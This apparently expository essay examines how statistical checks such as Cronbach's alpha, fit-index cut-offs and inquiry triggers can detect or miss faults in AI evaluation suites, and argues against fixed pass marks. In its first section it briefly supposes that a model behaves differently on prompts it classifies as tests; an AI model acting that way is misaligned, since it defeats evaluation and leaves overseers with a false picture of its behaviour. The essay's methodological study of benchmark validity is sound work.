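A fault that affects every task can leave the correlations between tasks unchanged, as when a grader takes ten points off every system's score on every task. Some shared faults even raise the correlations. Suppose a suite has five tasks, and each score is the system's ability plus an equal amount of random variation. The tasks then correlate at 0.5, and Cronbach's alpha is 0.83. Now suppose all five tasks leak, and systems vary as much in how much they have memorised as they do in ability. The correlations rise to 0.67 and alpha to 0.91. The suite looks more consistent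 because the tasks now also share memorisation, which makes up half of what they have in common.

Even when a fault leaves a trace, an analyst may miss it if the systems tested are few or similar. Suppose a wrong answer key gives a question a true correlation of -0.2 with the rest of the suite, and the analyst flags only correlations that are negative enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 80 unrelated systems, the analyst will flag the question about 55% of the time. If the 80 systems are so alike that they carry only as much information as 20 unrelated ones, the rate falls to about 22%. A model may also behave differently on prompts it classifies as tests, and no statistic calculated from its test answers would show this.

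Truong and colleagues connect the faults their study missed to a general result that no anomaly detection method works best for every kind of fault. An effective detector must be based on some prior assumption about what a fault looks like. They also note that their statistics don't examine other parts of validity, such as the consequences of using the scores.

Unlike a good result, a bad result gives people a specific place to look for a fault. It doesn't prove that a fault exists, but reading the question will often show whether one does.

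### How many alarms are false

The share of warnings that turn out to be right depends on how many faults there are to find. In GSM8K, the earlier team of reviewers marked 88 of 997 questions as faulty. Suppose a check flags 60% of faulty questions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. (These rates are for illustration and do not come from a study.) If *f* of the 997 questions are faulty, the share of flags that are right is

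$$\frac{0.6f}{0.6f+0.05(997-f)}$$

The table compares the original benchmark with one that has only 20 faulty questions.

| | 88 faulty questions | 20 faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions flagged | 53 | 12 |
| Sound questions flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 54% | 20% |
| Faulty questions missed | 35 | 8 |
| Share of unflagged questions that are faulty | 3.9% | 0.9% |

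The check works equally well in both columns, and its flags are less accurate in the second only because there are fewer faults to find. The share of flags that are false alarms should therefore grow as builders correct a suite. This also means that a precision figure from one benchmark, such as the 84% that Truong and colleagues achieved on their best one, is weak evidence of precision on another.

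Whether 20% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged questions. At ten minutes per question, a reviewer can read all 61 in about ten hours and find 12 faults, which would take about 100 hours if the reviewer read questions at random. The check therefore works very well for choosing which questions to read. But a builder who deleted every flagged question would lose 49 sound questions to remove 12 faulty ones, and those 49 might be the only ones that test some unusual skill.

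A pass-fail rule for the whole suite has a similar problem. A suite of 997 sound questions would produce about 50 flags, so a rule that allowed none would fail practically every suite of this size. If the rule instead fails suites with 62 or more flags, and false alarms are independent, a faultless suite fails only about 5% of the time. This rule catches nearly every suite with 88 faulty questions, but fewer than half of those with 20. False alarms are probably not independent, because the same systems answered all the questions, so the number of flags is harder to predict.

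Requiring a suite to pass several checks increases false alarms. If each of ten independent checks wrongly fails 5% of sound suites, about 40% of sound suites will fail at least one.

### The history of fixed cut-offs

Psychologists have used fixed cut-offs for decades, with discouraging results. Some of these cut-offs are used to judge how well factor models fit. The traditional chi-square test checks whether a model fits exactly, so in large samples it rejects models for trivial discrepancies. Researchers therefore turned to indexes that measure how closely a model fits, such as the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where 0 is perfect.

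The chi-square test and fit indices such as CFI and RMSEA can disagree about the same data. *A New Fit Assessment Framework for Common Factor Models Using Generalized Residuals* (2024) gives an example with a one-factor model of response times in a sample of 744. The chi-square was 60.35 on 20 degrees of freedom, which rejects the model decisively. But the CFI was 0.97 and the RMSEA 0.05, both within the usual limits, so most researchers would have accepted it.

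The first popular cut-off for such indexes was 0.90. Researchers usually credit it to a 1980 article by Peter Bentler and Douglas Bonett, which introduced one of the early indexes. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) found that Bentler and Bonett had written only that, in their experience, models scoring below 0.90 could usually be improved substantially. Of 32 later articles that cited them for the cut-off, 22 credited them with the claim that a model above 0.90 fits well, and only two reported their remark accurately.

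In *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis*, Hu and Bentler (1999) simulated data, fitted correct and incorrect models, and looked for the cut-offs that best separated the two. They concluded that most of the conventional cut-offs needed to change, and researchers adopted about 0.95 for the CFI and 0.06 for the RMSEA.

Marsh, Hau and Wen (2004), in *In search of golden rules*, found that larger samples made wrong models harder to reject in many of Hu and Bentler's simulations, when they should have made it easier. This happened because many of the wrong models fitted well enough to pass even the stricter cut-offs. Suppose a wrong model's CFI averages 0.96. If the index varies between small samples with a standard deviation of 0.02, it falls below 0.95 in 31% of them, compared with only 2% of large samples, where the standard deviation is 0.005. Whether such a model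 should count as wrong depends on how much error is acceptable, the limit that the cut-off was supposed to set. Marsh and colleagues found the indexes more useful for comparing related models than for judging one model alone.

Hu and Bentler had cautioned against treating their cut-offs as universal. Heene, Maraun and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is Mainly in the Nuisance Parameters*, cite a review in which almost 60% of studies used or mentioned these cut-offs, but few showed signs of heeding the cautions. They also point out that an index with a fixed cut-off is another yes-or-no test, like the chi-square test it was meant to replace.

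Heene and colleagues tested such pairings on simulated data with six factors, some of which influenced others. They varied the sample size, the number of items per factor and the strength of the loadings, then left out real links between factors to see which indexes detected the error. None of the pairings gave an entirely satisfactory balance between false alarms and missed errors. Two rejected far too many correct models, and another detected only fairly large errors. Results also depended on features unrelated to the error, such as the number of items. In some cases an important mistake in a model barely affects its fit.

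McNeish and Wolf (2023), in *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models*, propose tailoring the cut-off to each model instead of borrowing one from someone else's model. The analyst simulates data from the model under study and from slightly wrong versions of it, then picks the value that separates them. However, McNeish and Wolf (2024), in *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models*, acknowledge that earlier tailored methods covered only certain kinds of model and that their cut-offs did not always have a standard meaning.

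The analyst of a heuristic suite would also have to supply the model to simulate from, so the cut-off would apply to that model and not to whatever the builders had in mind.

### The 0.70 rule and important decisions

The rule that an alpha of at least 0.70 is acceptable has a similar history. Researchers usually cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally for it. Lance and colleagues report that Nunnally considered 0.70 sufficient only for the early stages of research, where a rough instrument saves time. He recommended 0.80 for most basic research, and at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, where important decisions depend on individual scores.

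Choosing an AI system by its score is usually a decision of this last kind. Suppose systems' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Two systems must then differ by about 15 points for the difference to be statistically significant if reliability is 0.70, or by about 6 points if it is 0.95. If the top ten systems on a leaderboard are all within 5 points of each other, the leaderboard could therefore pass the 0.70 rule easily and still be almost useless for choosing between them.

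A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single trait. Panayides's *Coefficient Alpha* demonstrates this with data from education. Suppose a suite has 500 mathematics questions and 500 etiquette questions, and the two abilities are unrelated. If questions of the same kind correlate at only 0.1, alpha for the whole suite is still 0.98.

### When a threshold becomes a target

When a number decides whether work is acceptable, people have a reason to reach it by any means available. For *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in more than 30,000 alpha values from general psychology journals, 89,000 from journals of industrial and organisational psychology, and 67,000 from a database of psychological tests. They found too many values at 0.70, and no justifiable measurement practice could explain the excess.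 Researchers may have adjusted their scales until alpha reached the 0.70 threshold, which Hussey and colleagues call "α-hacking", or journals may have published fewer of the scales that fell short.

A builder can easily inflate alpha by accident. If 40 systems answer a suite of 1,000 questions by tossing coins, alpha will be around 0. By chance, though, more than half of the questions will correlate positively with the total, and if the builder keeps only these, alpha rises to about 0.9. The suite is no better, and alpha would fall back to about 0 with 40 new coin-tossing systems. Deleting questions with negative correlations is common advice, so a builder who followed it in good faith could report high reliability for random answers.

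*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits benchmarks with giving developers an explicit target to optimise. A pass mark for a diagnostic such as alpha also gives suite builders a target, but a much worse one. Developers who raise a benchmark score may at least have improved their system, whereas builders can raise alpha just by dropping the bias and privacy tests from a safety suite.

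### When a passed check counts as evidence

The coin-tossing suite passes its reliability check only because the builder chose questions that would make it pass. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) calls this "bad evidence, no test". A result that fits a claim is no evidence for it if the method would almost certainly have produced such a result even if the claim were false.

Mayo's example comes from Duke University, where more than 100 patients joined trials of a statistical model for choosing cancer treatments. According to a student who raised concerns, the model's developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best. Independent researchers who kept the training and test data separate found the predictions were no better than chance.

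Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, set a standard for good evidence. A claim passes a *severe test* if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well had the claim been false. Mayo (2004) applies the same idea to errors. Failing to detect an error is a good sign that it is absent only if the test would very probably have detected it had it been present.

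Severity depends on the exact claim as well as on the test and its result. Suppose the earlier check, which flags 60% of faulty questions and 5% of sound ones, flags 55 of a suite's 997 questions. For each claim, the table shows how likely more than 55 flags would have been if the claim were only just false.

| Claim about the suite | Chance of more than 55 flags if it is only just false |
|---|---|
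| Fewer than 40 questions are faulty | 99% |
| Fewer than 20 questions are faulty | 77% |
| Fewer than 10 questions are faulty | 49% |

The result is strong evidence that the suite has fewer than 40 faulty questions and weak evidence that it has fewer than 20. It is no evidence that the suite has fewer than 10, because a suite with exactly 10 would produce a higher count about half the time. A pass can therefore support a definite claim if the claim is modest and someone knows how often the check detects faults.

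Planted-fault experiments can supply the detection rate, but if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, the test will be less severe than it looks. The claims also cover only the kinds of fault that the check can detect. A leak that affects every question might never produce a flag, so a low flag count is no evidence against such a leak. Nobody can calculate how often an invalid suite would pass all the usual checks, because that would require an account of how such a suite produces its answers. I therefore don't think any collection of passed diagnostics can be a severe test of validity as a whole.

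Many Bayesian statisticians reject Mayo's standard because they think only the results that occurred should affect our conclusions, but the practical advice is much the same. When a question passes the check, a Bayesian multiplies the odds that it is faulty by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. This is how the share of faulty questions in the earlier table fell from 8.8% to 3.9%. If the check passed faulty and sound questions equally often, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would not change the odds.

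### The case for yes-or-no rules

People who run institutions can reasonably find this unhelpful. A developer has to decide whether to release a suite, and a hospital has to decide whether to buy a system. A regulator needs a rule that treats companies alike and that companies can follow without guessing how an official will judge their factor analysis.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman defended yes-or-no tests on such grounds. He saw a test as a rule for action, justified because people who follow it will rarely make mistakes in the long run. He didn't think it had to show how strong the evidence is in any one case. A regulator that applied the 62-flag rule to 200 faultless suites would wrongly fail about ten. The regulator could decide in advance whether that error rate was tolerable, which is impossible when each decision rests on an expert's impression.

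Warnings without consequences are also easy to ignore. Researchers with large samples routinely dismiss a significant chi-square result because they know the test is oversensitive, and they sometimes dismiss a real problem with it. Naveed and colleagues similarly found, in their review of AI systems in use, that software now does much of the work of detecting problems, but investigating and responding still depend heavily on people. They conclude that monitoring works only if an organisation assigns responsibility, has a procedure for escalating problems, and can act on them. An alert about an evaluation suite would probably need the same support.

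These are good arguments for having rules, but a regulator can base a rule on whether the builders investigated each warning and published what they found, rather than on the value of a diagnostic. That is also a yes-or-no question, and builders can't comply with the rule by deleting the privacy test.

### Triggers that oblige an inquiry

A response can vary with the evidence. Doshi-Velez and Glassman describe how an email filter moves some messages straight to the spam folder but only labels others as suspicious, leaving the decision to the reader. The builders of a suite could set similar rules before they see any results. The numbers in the examples below are only illustrations.

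| Trigger | Inquiry | What happens to the score meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A question's correlation with the rest falls below -0.2 | Two people read the question, key and answers | It stays |
| A frozen system moves more than three standard deviations | Someone checks the change log and re-marks stored answers | It carries a notice |
| An agent that does nothing scores within 5 points of a real one | Someone reads the tasks that it passed | The builders report those tasks separately |
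| The grader gives the same mark whatever the answer | Someone repairs the grader | The builders withdraw it |

A false alarm under the first rule takes up a few minutes of two people's time, so the trigger can be fairly sensitive. False alarms under the other rules take more time, and builders should account for that when setting those triggers. If they run ten independent checks every quarter, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, they have an 87% chance of at least one unnecessary inquiry a year. That is acceptable if an inquiry takes an afternoon, but after a few fruitless month-long inquiries people would stop taking them seriously.

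Builders should be able to override a trigger, because the question or task may be sound, but they should record the reason and who accepted it. This record can become a formality. For example, "the sample was large" is a true explanation for many significant chi-square results, and researchers can write it without looking at the data. A reason is more useful if someone could have found it to be false. The analyst could instead show which pairs of items the model fits badly and by how much. *A New Fit Assessment Framework* offers diagnostics for this. For a question with a negative correlation, two reviewers could independently record what they think the right answer is before they see the key.

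Builders who want to avoid an inquiry can game triggers too, by deleting questions likely to set them off before running the official check. They have less incentive to do this than with a pass mark, because a trigger leads to extra work rather than rejection. Publishing the number of deleted questions would help, as would repeating the check on systems whose results weren't used to choose the questions. The coin-tossing suite would fail this repeat check.

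Automatic failure makes sense only when a fault makes the score meaningless, whatever construct the evaluation is supposed to measure. This happens if the answer key is off by one row, so that the grader marks each answer against the key for the next question, or if the results belong to a different system from the one named on the leaderboard. Recognising either fault takes little judgement.

Most serious faults in an evaluation suite invalidate some interpretations of its scores but not others. For example, an agent that does nothing passes some of τ-bench's airline tasks, so the total score doesn't measure useful work. The tasks that require a change to the database can still show whether an agent made the right change. When this happens, the suite's builders should withdraw the claim that failed and keep the data.

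Builders can test their triggers by planting a fault without telling the people who run the suite. If the check raises an alarm but nobody investigates, improving the statistic won't help.
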